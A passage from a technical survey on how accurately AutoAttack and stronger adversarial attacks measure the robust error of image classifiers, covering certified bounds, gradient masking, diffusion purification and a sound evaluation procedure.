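Even when AutoAttack lowers a published robust accuracy a lot, its estimate can still be far too high. For the network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest activations, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.50%, one of the biggest corrections in the study. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered it further to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 11% of the test images.

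The re-evaluation is good evidence that AutoAttack did better than almost all the evaluations that researchers had designed for their own defences, but it doesn't show how close AutoAttack comes to the true robust error. Croce and Hein claim only the former when they recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. Estimating the remaining gap requires classifiers for which something is known about the true robust error.

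### Classifiers with proofs

A proof of robustness limits how many errors an attack can have missed. Two classifiers in these evaluations have a proven bound on robust error that is close to their AutoAttack result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained both in 2020 with a method designed to make robustness easy to prove.

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 55.27% | 1.62% |
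| Robust error found by AutoAttack | 67.36% | 6.04% |
| Certified robust error | 67.76% | 6.68% |
| Largest possible gap | 0.40 points | 0.64 points |

The true robust error lies between the second and third rows, so AutoAttack missed at most 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and at most 64 of the MNIST images.

These gaps are larger relative to the boundary error, which counts only the images that a network misclassifies under attack but not otherwise. Most of the CIFAR-10 network's errors occur without an attack. AutoAttack found a boundary error of 12.09% for this network, and the true value is at most 12.49%, so it missed at most about 3% of the vulnerable images. For the MNIST network, it found 4.42% and the true value is at most 5.06%, so it may have missed as many as one vulnerable image in eight.

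The MNIST network is also one of the 49 from the 2020 study, and the proof turns its drop into a real measure of quality. The published robust accuracy was 96.38%. AutoAttack lowered it by 2.42 points, and no attack could have lowered it by more than 3.06. AutoAttack thus closed at least 79% of the distance between the published figure and the truth. (Most of the credit goes to Square Attack, which reached 93.97% by itself, while the best of the gradient-based attacks stopped at 94.88%.)

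The CIFAR-10 network is not typical. It has five layers and mislabels more than half of the unaltered images, whereas the leading classifiers on the same leaderboard mislabel 5 to 8%. More generally, a certificate comes close to the truth when few ReLUs in the network can switch on or off within the ball, and such a network is nearly linear there. For a linear classifier, the sign of the gradient already gives the best attack. Good certificates may therefore exist mainly for networks that are easy to attack, in which case AutoAttack's success on them is weak evidence that it works on others. The MNIST network is a partial counterexample, since the gradient-based attacks did noticeably worse on it than random patches did.

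Certificates are so far of little help for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness by a wide margin when the training did not involve certification. RobustBench therefore reports only the results of attacks.

### Exact verifiers on small networks

An exact verifier avoids loose certificates, but it only works on small networks. In the earlier MNIST example from Tjeng and colleagues, PGD's estimate was almost ten percentage points below the exact robust error. This shows that an attack can substantially underestimate robust error, but it is weaker evidence about AutoAttack, which is much stronger than the PGD of that time.

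The largest comparison of this kind is by Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They trained nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. A third of the networks had standard training, a third had adversarial training, and a third had a form of adversarial training that also makes verification easier. For more than 2,200 test images per dataset, they used the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues to compute the exact distance to the nearest point with a different label. They compared this with the distance to the nearest such point found by any of seven simple attacks. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

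The distances the attacks found were on average 4.1% too long for MNIST and 2.2% too long for CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the MNIST images, the excess was less than 1/255, the smallest step that an image file can represent.

Suppose an attack always overestimates the distance by 2.2%. At ε = 8/255 it then misses the images whose true distance lies between 7.83/255 and 8/255. If the distances of the test images were spread evenly from 0 to 16/255, these would be about 1% of all images, and the attack would underestimate the robust error by about one percentage point. The size of this underestimate depends on how many images lie near the limit. Real attacks don't err so evenly. They may find the exact distance for most images and be far off for a few, which can give the same average error.

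This result may not hold for AutoAttack. The pool included PGD and DeepFool, which are related to APGD and FAB, but none of AutoAttack's own four attacks. Marro and Lombardi also had to exclude the images on which the verifier did not finish, 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and these may well be hard for attacks too. They have published their networks and exact results as a dataset called UG100, so it would be easy and informative to run AutoAttack on the same images.

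There is one comparison of AutoAttack itself with a complete verifier, in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022), and its result is less favorable to AutoAttack. The verifier starts from the relaxed problem described earlier, in which the output of a ReLU may lie anywhere in a triangle around its true value. For each ReLU, it measures how far the relaxed solution is from obeying the ReLU exactly. In the earlier example, the relaxed problem allowed an output of 4/3 for an input of 1, an error of 1/3. The verifier adds up these errors and tries to reduce the sum to zero by switching ReLUs on and off, partly at random. If the sum reaches zero, the solution is a real adversarial example.

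On 120 MNIST problems, this search improved on AutoAttack's perturbation bound in 53.3% of cases, by 26.3% on average. If AutoAttack's smallest successful perturbation had size 0.100, a 26.3% improvement would reduce it to about 0.074.

That is a much larger shortfall than Marro and Lombardi found with simpler attacks. This may be partly because three of their seven attacks look for the nearest error, whereas in AutoAttack only FAB does, and the other three attacks stop at any error within a given ε. The networks also differed. A shortfall in distance affects the estimated robust error only for images whose true distance is below ε and whose estimated distance is above it. Still, the experiment shows that AutoAttack can miss a good deal on small MNIST networks, which are the only ones where its estimates can be checked.

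### Stronger attacks on large networks

For the large networks at the top of the leaderboard, the only available test is to attack them harder and see whether the robust accuracy keeps falling. RobustBench shows the AutoAttack result next to the lowest robust accuracy known for each classifier. For 11 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the lower figure comes from the developers' own evaluation, which combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that aims at a different wrong class at each restart. The extra attack lowered the robust accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 points, and by 0.05 on average. (Five other entries, all for defences with unusual components, have larger gaps.)

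Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found higher robust errors with less computation in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. Their attack, A³, is PGD with the CW loss and two additions.

The first addition is a way of choosing the starting point. Before each run, the attack gives every class a random weight and moves the image to raise the weighted sum of the logits. After the first round, it favours weights with the same signs as those that led to successful attacks. The useful signs differ between classifiers. For some classifiers, the attack succeeds more often after a start that raises the logit of the correct class, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

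AutoAttack spends most of its time on images that it will never break. A³'s second addition is to rank the images by their loss at the start of each new round and drop the least promising ones. This leaves more iterations for the remaining images. The share it drops grows by ten percentage points per round until it reaches 90%, and then more slowly to 97%.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested 35 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100, and the A³ attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a consistent result, but the differences are small, averaging 0.13 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for CIFAR-100. A³ needed about a tenth as many forward passes as AutoAttack and a fifth as many backward passes.

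Six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers are also among the 11 with a MultiTargeted result, so the three evaluations can be compared directly on these six. The table gives their robust accuracies.

| Network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack + MultiTargeted | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% | 65.78% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.25% | 64.20% | 64.19% |
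| WideResNet-28-10 | 89.48% | 62.80% | 62.76% | 62.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.75% | 60.73% | 60.66% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.20% | 57.14% | 57.08% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 85.64% | 56.86% | 56.82% | 56.76% |

The six classifiers rank in the same order in every column. A³ gives the lowest value for each classifier, so AutoAttack did not reach the true value, even with MultiTargeted added.

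The gap between A³ and AutoAttack is at most 0.16 points on 29 of the 35 CIFAR-10 classifiers and between 0.2 and 0.5 points on the other six. Weaker attacks had already overestimated the robustness of most of these six, including the classifier of Atzmon and colleagues (which has extremely large logits), a classifier trained with MMA, and three whose published robust accuracy fell by 23 to 32 points in the 2020 re-evaluation. AutoAttack thus seems to miss more on such networks.

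Attacks published since then have not widened the gap on ordinary networks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chooses target classes by assuming that the network is almost linear at the scale of an adversarial perturbation, rather than by taking the highest logits. The paper reports better results than AutoAttack on several robust classifiers for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in less than a fifth of the time. It makes sense that the gains are on these datasets, because AutoAttack already tries every wrong class on CIFAR-10. The 2025 loss of Yu, Xu and colleagues, discussed earlier, did slightly worse than AutoAttack on their strongest CIFAR-10 classifier.

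Croce and colleagues promised in 2021 to replace AutoAttack if a new automatic attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. In April 2026 the leaderboard still used AutoAttack. A³ comes close to meeting the condition, judging by the results in its paper, but a gain of 0.1 points is perhaps too small to justify losing comparability with years of published figures.

Using a reduced version of AutoAttack raises the estimated robust accuracy by more than moving on to A³ lowers it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation without FAB and with 40 iterations instead of 100. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench, which uses the standard version. Moving from the standard version to A³ lowers the estimate by another 0.1 points. This levelling off would be expected near the true value, but also if this whole family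 of attacks had reached its limit.

### What agreement between attacks is worth

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the strongest general-purpose attacks agree with AutoAttack to within about 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that AutoAttack comes close to the true robust error only if the attacks are unlikely to all miss adversarial examples for the same images.

They have a lot in common. APGD, MultiTargeted, A³ and most newer attacks are variants of PGD. Their losses are close relatives too, as *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* shows for its own new loss. Let p_y be the probability of the correct class and p_max the highest probability of any wrong class. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, and a targeted version is log p_max. Their sum is log p_max − log p_y, which is exactly the CW loss. The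 new loss is p_max − p_y, and its gradient is

p_y · (gradient of −log p_y) + p_max · (gradient of log p_max).

So the CW loss and the new loss both push the image in some mixture of the same two directions. In practice, a better mixture finds a few more errors. But if neither direction leads to the adversarial example near some image, no mixture of them is likely to find it, and a new attack of this type will reproduce the old result.

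Two attacks can give similar results and both greatly underestimate the robust error. On the classifier of Atzmon and colleagues, PGD and APGD with the cross-entropy loss gave robust accuracies within about half a point of each other, but AutoAttack gave one about 39 points lower. PGD and APGD had both relied on the same vanishing gradient.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it provides a more independent, though rough, check on the other attacks. On the classifier of Carmon and colleagues, the 10,000 test images include 2,306 that the classifier labels correctly when they are unaltered but that Square Attack alone breaks. Targeted APGD misses at most one of these, since the full ensemble finds only one more error than targeted APGD does. If the images that Square Attack breaks were a random sample of all the vulnerable ones, targeted APGD would be missing about one vulnerable image in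 2,300, or one or two in total. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many in the second catch were already marked.

The images that Square Attack breaks are not a random sample. It is the weaker attack here, so it mostly breaks easy images, and an image that APGD misses is unlikely to be easy. A³ confirms this, as it broke 11 more images than the entire AutoAttack ensemble on the same classifier.

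A proof covers every point in the ball, including those that no known attack would try. The certificate for the small CIFAR-10 network shows that the gap between AutoAttack's estimate and the true robust error is at most 0.40 points. No comparable proof exists for the WideResNets in the table above, so their gap could be larger than the 0.1 points found with A³.

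## When does AutoAttack report too low a robust error?

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks have given estimates of the robust error only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. On other classifiers AutoAttack's estimate was several points too low, and on a few, 30 to 50 points. Most of these classifiers have an unusual component that an attack with fixed settings can't handle.

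The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench documents three such components. For each, the table gives the robust error from AutoAttack and the highest robust error that any attack has found. Three of the rows are for additions to networks that have their own leaderboard entries, so the last column gives the network's robust error without the addition.

| Component | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Without the component |
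|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 81.50% | 92.60% | not listed |
| Neural ODE block | 28.72% | 35.80% | 33.44% |
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 24.72% | 26.90% | 26.29% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 27.92% | 31.06% | 28.93% |

Under AutoAttack, the neural ODE block appears to lower its network's robust error by 4.7 points, and MeanSparse appears to lower that of its two networks by 1.6 and 1.0 points. Under the better attacks, all three networks have a higher robust error than they had without these additions. The larger MeanSparse network would lead the leaderboard with AutoAttack's estimate of 24.72%, but the better attack raises the estimate to 26.90%, which puts it second, behind the network that it extends.

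The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the original networks, without MeanSparse, have been tested only with AutoAttack. But if AutoAttack's estimates of their robust error are too low by the usual tenth or two of a percentage point, MeanSparse still doesn't help.

### Jumps, flat spots and borrowed examples

k-Winners-Take-All is the layer by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A small example shows how it misleads an attack. Suppose the input is a single number x, the original is x = 0 and ε is 0.1. Two neurons compute 1 + 0.5x and 0.99 + x, the layer keeps the larger of the two, and the margin is the first output minus the second. At x = 0 the first neuron wins and the margin is 1. Its slope is 0.5, so an attack that follows the gradient lowers x to −0.1, where the margin is 0.95, and stays there. But above x = 0.02 the second neuron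 wins, and the margin drops to about −1. The error lies in the direction that the gradient advises against.

A random step to x = 0.1 finds the error at once. This is why Square Attack does best on such networks, and why the better evaluation on RobustBench only raised its number of restarts from one to 30. Another remedy is to estimate the slope from the network's outputs at many random points nearby. Some of those points lie beyond the jump in the output, so the estimate accounts for it. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of attack on a different k-Winners-Take-All network, which also had adversarial training, and reached a robust error of 99.84%.

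MeanSparse replaces activations that are close to their average with the average. Suppose an activation averages 2.0 and the layer replaces every value between 1.7 and 2.3 with 2.0. If the current value is 2.1, small changes to it don't affect the output, so the gradient through this activation is zero. An attack that needs to push the value past 2.3 can't use this gradient to find the right direction.

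The better evaluation kept APGD but computed its gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real network forwards, then replaces the troublesome layer with a smoother function when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity, which ignores the layer. The attack then keeps pushing the activation up from 2.1 until it leaves the flat spot. Success still depends on the label the real network returns.

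A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that this defence's developers originally attacked it with the adjoint method, which obtains a gradient by solving a second equation instead of backpropagating through the solver's steps. RobustBench's better figure adds a transfer attack, which needs no knowledge of how the block works. The attack uses adversarial examples that APGD made for the underlying network without the block. Many of them also fool the defended network, because the two networks share most of their computation.

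Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called such failures "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the three types they distinguished: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients. They also proposed three remedies, including BPDA and the averaging method EoT. k-Winners-Take-All and MeanSparse have shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because the function has breaks or flat parts.

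### Classifiers that use random numbers

Some defences make random choices every time they classify an image, such as rotating it by a random angle. The gradient then varies from run to run, so a step that helps the attack in one run may hurt it in the next. AutoAttack's "rand" version averages gradients over several runs to reduce this noise.

In 2020, Croce and Hein considered averaging gradients sufficient for attacking randomised defences. They tested nine cases and found a higher robust error than the original papers had reported in all of them, by more than ten points in seven. A year later, however, Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers from RobustBench, arguing that averaging gradients is often effective but might not be enough.

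AutoAttack can also report too low a robust error when a classifier's labels depend on chance, and better attacks can't remove this problem. The definition of robust error above assumes that a classifier always gives the same point the same label. If the label can change between runs, the definition must also specify what counts as an error. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier in 30% of runs. If the attacker may submit the image only once, the chance of an error is 30%. If the attacker may submit it ten times and needs to succeed only once, the chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The same classifier can therefore have a low or a very high robust error, depending on how many attempts the threat model allows.

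### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a long computation. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. The defence first mixes the input x with random noise,

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise over dozens of steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The idea is that the noise drowns out the attacker's perturbation and the denoising restores a natural image.

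Attacking the whole system requires the gradient through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most graphics cards have, so early evaluations used shortcuts. The developers of DiffPure, the best-known defence of this type, used the adjoint method together with EoT, but *ADBM* (2024) reports that later work found this attack to be flawed. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* shows how much the gradient matters. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DiffPure's robust error was 18.55% under BPDA and 53.16% under an attack that backpropagated through the denoising steps. The same paper found AutoAttack less successful against these defences than PGD with averaged gradients, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger of the two.

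Even the stronger attacks of 2023 had weaknesses. *ADBM* criticises one for not computing the full gradient and another for using too few iterations or too few random samples. *DiffAttack* (2023) varied the number of denoising steps and found that defences with few steps were vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute. This means that some of the measured robustness of denoising defences came from the difficulty of computing their gradients.

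In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every existing attack implementation they examined. One fault came from rounding. A widely used solver library changes the time steps slightly, so the backward pass could query the diffusion model at different times from the forward pass. Another was noise in the averaged gradients, because standard attack code, including AutoAttack's, purified the random samples one after another, which was so slow that researchers used only a few. Kassis and colleagues process the samples in parallel and use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

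With the faults corrected, AutoAttack did much better than the earlier attacks, even when a single purification decided whether it had succeeded. Here the gradients that researchers had given AutoAttack were a bigger problem than the choice of attacks in the ensemble. Kassis and colleagues then counted an image as an error if any of several purifications led to a wrong label, and the robust error rose above 82.81%. Part of that rise comes from the stricter criterion, as in the example with ten attempts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with DiffPure's 53.16%.

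Researchers disagree about what else makes these defences hard to attack. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) blames the averaging itself. If brightening a pixel would help fool half of the random runs and darkening it would help fool the other half, the average gradient is close to zero. The DiffHammer attack therefore concentrates on the runs that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reply that this and similar refinements weaken the attack, and that plain gradients work better if the code computes them correctly. They also prove that an attack with plain gradients steers the diffusion model, so that the purified image itself becomes misleading. The proof establishes what the attack optimises but not how often it succeeds, so the claim that plain gradients work better rests on experiments.

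Both groups agree that one random run is not a valid test. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports them. It studied an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that the defences mostly use randomness to evade the attack and can't really remove adversarial perturbations.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together in smooth patterns. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purification method, reports that two standard purifiers had a robust error of 100% under this attack and that its own method had a much lower one. The attack limits changes with a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm limit like 8/255, so these results belong to a different threat model. Given the history of this type of defence, it would be wise to wait for an independent attack on the new method before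 relying on its result.

### When the loss has the wrong goal

An attack can also fail on a network whose gradients are good. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng et al., 2026) describes a defence that gives every class a second, "dummy" logit, so a network for ten classes has twenty logits. During training, the network learns to assign unaltered images to the ordinary class and attacked images to the dummy class. When it classifies an image, it converts any dummy class back to the ordinary one, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat".

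Suppose a classifier gives an image of a cat the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. The losses in AutoAttack treat the attack as successful when any other class overtakes the correct one, and dummy cat is the closest. The attack might end with 1 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. This is a success according to the loss, but the classifier still returns "cat". To produce a real error, the attack has to raise the logit for dog above those for both cat and dummy cat.

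DAWA therefore lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy at the same time, with weights that it adjusts during the attack. On the leading defence of this kind, AutoAttack found a robust error of 41.39% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, while DAWA found 70.48%. On another network with dummy classes, AutoAttack found 43.20%. DAWA found 64.40% with 100 iterations, and 73.58% with 1,000 iterations that included targeted attacks.

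These results come from a single recent paper, but adversarial examples are easy to check. The results matter because the defence doesn't look suspicious from outside. Its gradients aren't zero, it uses no random numbers, and it doesn't run an optimisation loop.

### Masking as an accident of training

Gradient masking can occur without a special layer. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues repeatedly trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, changing only the random seed. The table compares two of these runs.

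| | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 46.37% | 44.07% |
| PGD, ten steps | 75.59% | 71.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 76.07% | 80.76% |
| APGD, DLR | 78.72% | 81.15% |
| FAB | 78.33% | 80.80% |
| Square Attack | 75.74% | 87.85% |
| AutoAttack | 79.73% | 89.58% |

Under AutoAttack, the second network's robust error is almost ten points higher than the first's. Square Attack, normally the weakest of the four attacks, contributes most to this result. Someone who relied on ten-step PGD would choose the second network, because it seems better on both standard and robust error.

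Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its robust accuracy was at least eight percentage points lower under Square Attack than under ten-step PGD. With the settings used for the table, seven of ten runs were unstable. When they halved the batch size, all ten were. Doubling either the batch size or the weight of the robustness term in the training loss prevented the problem. During some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images better than unaltered ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had adapted to the gradient-based attack used in training.

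They treat AutoAttack's figure of 89.58% as the reliable one, and using it does prevent the wrong choice here. But it may still be too low, because more restarts of Square Attack might find more errors, as they did on the k-Winners-Take-All network.

Li and colleagues also use a direct check for masked gradients, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let x* be the point where an attack stopped and g the gradient of the loss there. Then

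FOSC = maximum of (x′ − x*) · g over all x′ in B(x).

The FOSC is the additional loss that the attack could gain inside the ball if the slope stayed the same. A value near zero means that the attack can gain little more by following the gradient. A large value means that it stopped with much left to gain, which is typical of a rugged loss surface. However, the FOSC is also zero if the gradient g has vanished, even though the attack has achieved nothing.

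### Searching for the right attack automatically

In each of these cases, somebody had to work out why the standard attack failed. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried to automate this work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), assembles a new attack for each defence. It is different from the A³ attack of Liu and colleagues, which is one fixed method.

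The tool proceeds as follows.

1. It looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries BPDA on each layer that might need it, removes layers that can be taken out without changing the size of the data, and runs APGD on every version. Only adversarial examples that also fool the original network count.
2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images.
3. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and tests again, until one attack remains.
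4. It removes the images that this attack breaks and searches for another attack on the rest. By default it builds a sequence of three.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. On ten of them, their tool found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images, compared with AutoAttack. They had strengthened AutoAttack by adding BPDA where a defence contained non-differentiable parts, because all of its gradient-based attacks would otherwise have failed there. But on five leading adversarially trained networks, the robust error never rose by more than 0.08 points.

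Two of the tests are almost controlled experiments. Yao and colleagues took a classifier with a robust error of 94.85% under AutoAttack and added two components, JPEG compression of the image and a layer that distorts the output probabilities. AutoAttack then reported 84.73%, as if the additions had made the classifier more robust. The automated search removed the distorting layer and measured 94.76%, almost the original value. Adding the same components to a much more robust network lowered AutoAttack's estimate from 39.96% to 39.28%, and the search measured the original 39.96%.

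The largest gain was on a defence with a detector, which may reject an image instead of labelling it. An attack has to both fool the classifier and get past the detector, but AutoAttack's losses depend only on the classifier. AutoAttack found a robust error of 22.36%, while the search found 60.46% with three attacks and 73.13% with eight. The developers' own combination of attacks found 68.4%. On another detector, the best attack was a fairly weak form of PGD, because stronger attacks made the network overconfident in the wrong class, which let the detector recognise them.

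The search can also report too low a robust error, even when its result is close to AutoAttack's. For an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network at ε = 4/255, AutoAttack gave a robust error of 35.09% and the search gave 36.44%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, the search found 82.30%. Finding the attack took 26 hours and running it took another 38, compared with less than three hours to run AutoAttack. With the normal time limit, the search would have found a much higher robust error than AutoAttack on nine defences instead of ten.

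The tool can also combine only the parts it contains, and Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep inventing new ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can independently write attacks on published defences. Results varied greatly between the models of early 2025. One defence had an accuracy of 84.6% without an attack. A combination of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 reduced this to 0.7%, while o1 alone left it at 82.7%. A failed attack by such a system is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

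### Restrictions, warnings and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test, which a defence must survive but can't use as proof that it works.

RobustBench's three admission rules exclude classifiers on which its developers expect the test to fail. One rule excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, because only attacks that don't use gradients work on them, and these tend to be weaker. Another excludes random classifiers, which have the problems described above. The third excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each image, because computing their gradients takes an extreme amount of computation or is very hard, and evaluators usually have to design losses by hand. Croce and colleagues say that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and they intend to relax them once a reliable standard test exists. They argue that most defences of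 these types make the attack harder without substantially improving robustness, which fits the record of diffusion-based purification.

For the remaining classifiers, the code prints warnings. Some appear when a network violates one of the restrictions, for instance because its gradients are zero or its output is random. Another appears when Square Attack adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the robust error found by the gradient-based attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggested the reasoning for this warning in their 2019 guidelines for evaluating defences. An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so if a black-box attack such as Square Attack does better, something is wrong with the gradients.

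This warning works well for k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack added more than ten points, but it appears only when Square Attack succeeds. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack's results, because the ensemble includes an attack that needs no gradients. That is reasonable for the adversarially trained networks in that paper, but it isn't true in general. AutoAttack included Square Attack when it underestimated the robust error of the neural ODE defence by seven points and that of the two MeanSparse networks by two and three points. RobustBench marks the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse entries.

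The alternative is an adaptive attack, which someone designs after studying how the defence works. All the more accurate figures in this section come from attacks adapted to the defence, even if the change was as small as running Square Attack 30 times. Tramèr and colleagues used nine different loss functions to break their thirteen defences, which suggests that a single fixed loss works against only a limited range of defences.

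Adaptive evaluation can also underestimate robust error, because it depends on the evaluator's skill and persistence. Each of those thirteen papers had already included an adaptive attack by the defence's own developers, and all of these attacks were too weak. Croce and Hein found that papers which tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could still overestimate robustness. A fixed ensemble at least applies the same attacks to every defence, and nobody can weaken it by choosing poor settings.

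An evaluation can use both AutoAttack and adaptive attacks, and RobustBench accepts adaptive evaluations from outside researchers. For most entries, AutoAttack's result is still the best known. This may be because stronger attacks found no further errors or because nobody has submitted one.

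## How should the two errors be measured and reported?

With any attack, the measured robust error will be wrong if the attack receives the wrong inputs or the evaluator miscounts the results. For AutoAttack and an ordinary classifier, the following procedure gives a sound measurement.

1. Fix the norm and ε, and scale the pixel values so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Put any normalisation of the pixel values inside the model, and make the model return logits.
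3. Switch the model to evaluation mode.
4. Run the model on every test image and count the wrong labels. Their share is the standard error.
5. Attack only the images that the model labels correctly.
6. After each attack, run the model on the altered images and pass on those that still get the correct label.
7. Check that every adversarial example lies within ε of its original and that its values lie between 0 and 1.
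8. Add the errors from step 4 to the images that any attack broke, and divide by the number of test images.

AutoAttack's code handles steps 4 to 6 and the count. For step 7, it only prints the largest perturbation and the highest and lowest pixel values, so someone has to check them.

### Mistakes and their direction

| Mistake | Measured robust error |
|---|---|
| Applying ε to normalised values | too low |
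| Cutting normalised values off at 0 and 1 | too high |
| Returning probabilities instead of logits | too low |
| Leaving the network in training mode | too low or too high |
| Accepting altered images outside the ball | too high |
| Leaving out images that the classifier already mislabels | too low |
| Reporting the best single attack instead of combining attacks image by image | too low |
| Choosing the network by its result on the test images | too low |

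The first two mistakes have the same cause. Many networks subtract the average from each colour value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 on the scale from 0 to 1. If this happens before the image reaches the attack, differences between values become about four times as large. A change of 8/255 in the attack's input then corresponds to only about 2/255 in the original image, a quarter of the intended limit.

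With AutoAttack, the error is usually in the other direction. Croce and Hein specify that the model must accept values from 0 to 1, and the attacks clip every value to that range. Suppose the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25, and a pixel has the value 100 out of 255, or 0.39. Normalisation turns it into −0.43, and the attack moves it to 0, which corresponds to a pixel value of 127.5. The pixel has changed by 27.5 steps instead of at most 8. The printout at the end would reveal the mistake, because it would show a largest perturbation far above 0.031.

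A model that returns probabilities causes a less visible problem, because the cross-entropy loss converts its outputs to probabilities a second time. Rounding may already have set the wrong classes' probabilities to exactly 0, in which case the gradient vanishes, as it does with very large logits.

Evaluation mode matters because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, and batch normalisation rescales activations using averages over the batch, the group of images processed together. In training mode, an image's predicted label can therefore depend on the other images in its batch, and AutoAttack regroups the images after every attack. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, this dependence is part of the defence, since the proposed classifier compares each image with class averages computed partly from the current batch. For such a classifier,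 the robust error is well defined only if the report also states how the evaluator formed the batches.

Even harmless-looking preprocessing can change a ranking. RobustBench also has a leaderboard for ImageNet photographs with fog, blur and similar damage. In 2022, Croce and colleagues discovered that their code resized and cropped these images, which were already the right size. Removing this step changed the order of the top two classifiers. Comparing the standard error from step 4 with the published figure for the same network is a quick way to catch such differences before spending hours on attacks.

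### A real run

The RaWideResNet-70-16 classifier from the 2023 paper *Robust Principles* ranks fourth on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. A public log records an AutoAttack run on this classifier with all 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255. The log lists accuracies and cumulative times, from which readers can calculate the errors and the hours each stage took.

| Stage | Images attacked | New errors | Still correct | Error so far | Hours |
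|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 673 | 9,327 | 6.73% | not given |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 9,327 | 1,937 | 7,390 | 26.10% | 0.5 |
| Targeted APGD | 7,390 | 282 | 7,108 | 28.92% | 3.5 |
| Targeted FAB | 7,108 | 1 | 7,107 | 28.93% | 6.3 |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 7,107 | 28.93% | 13.2 |

The standard error is 6.73% and the robust error is at least 28.93%, matching the leaderboard's robust accuracy of 71.07%. The attacks broke 2,220 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the boundary error is at least 22.20%. In the last lines of the log, the largest perturbation is 0.03137, which is 8/255 to five decimals, and the pixel values are between 0 and 1.

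Some papers report an "attack success rate" instead of a robust error, and the term has two meanings. It can mean the share of attacked images on which the attacks succeeded, which is 2,220 of 9,327 here, or 23.8%. Melis and colleagues use it to mean the robust error itself, which is 28.93% here. A reader who took 23.8% for the robust error would overestimate the robust accuracy by about five points.

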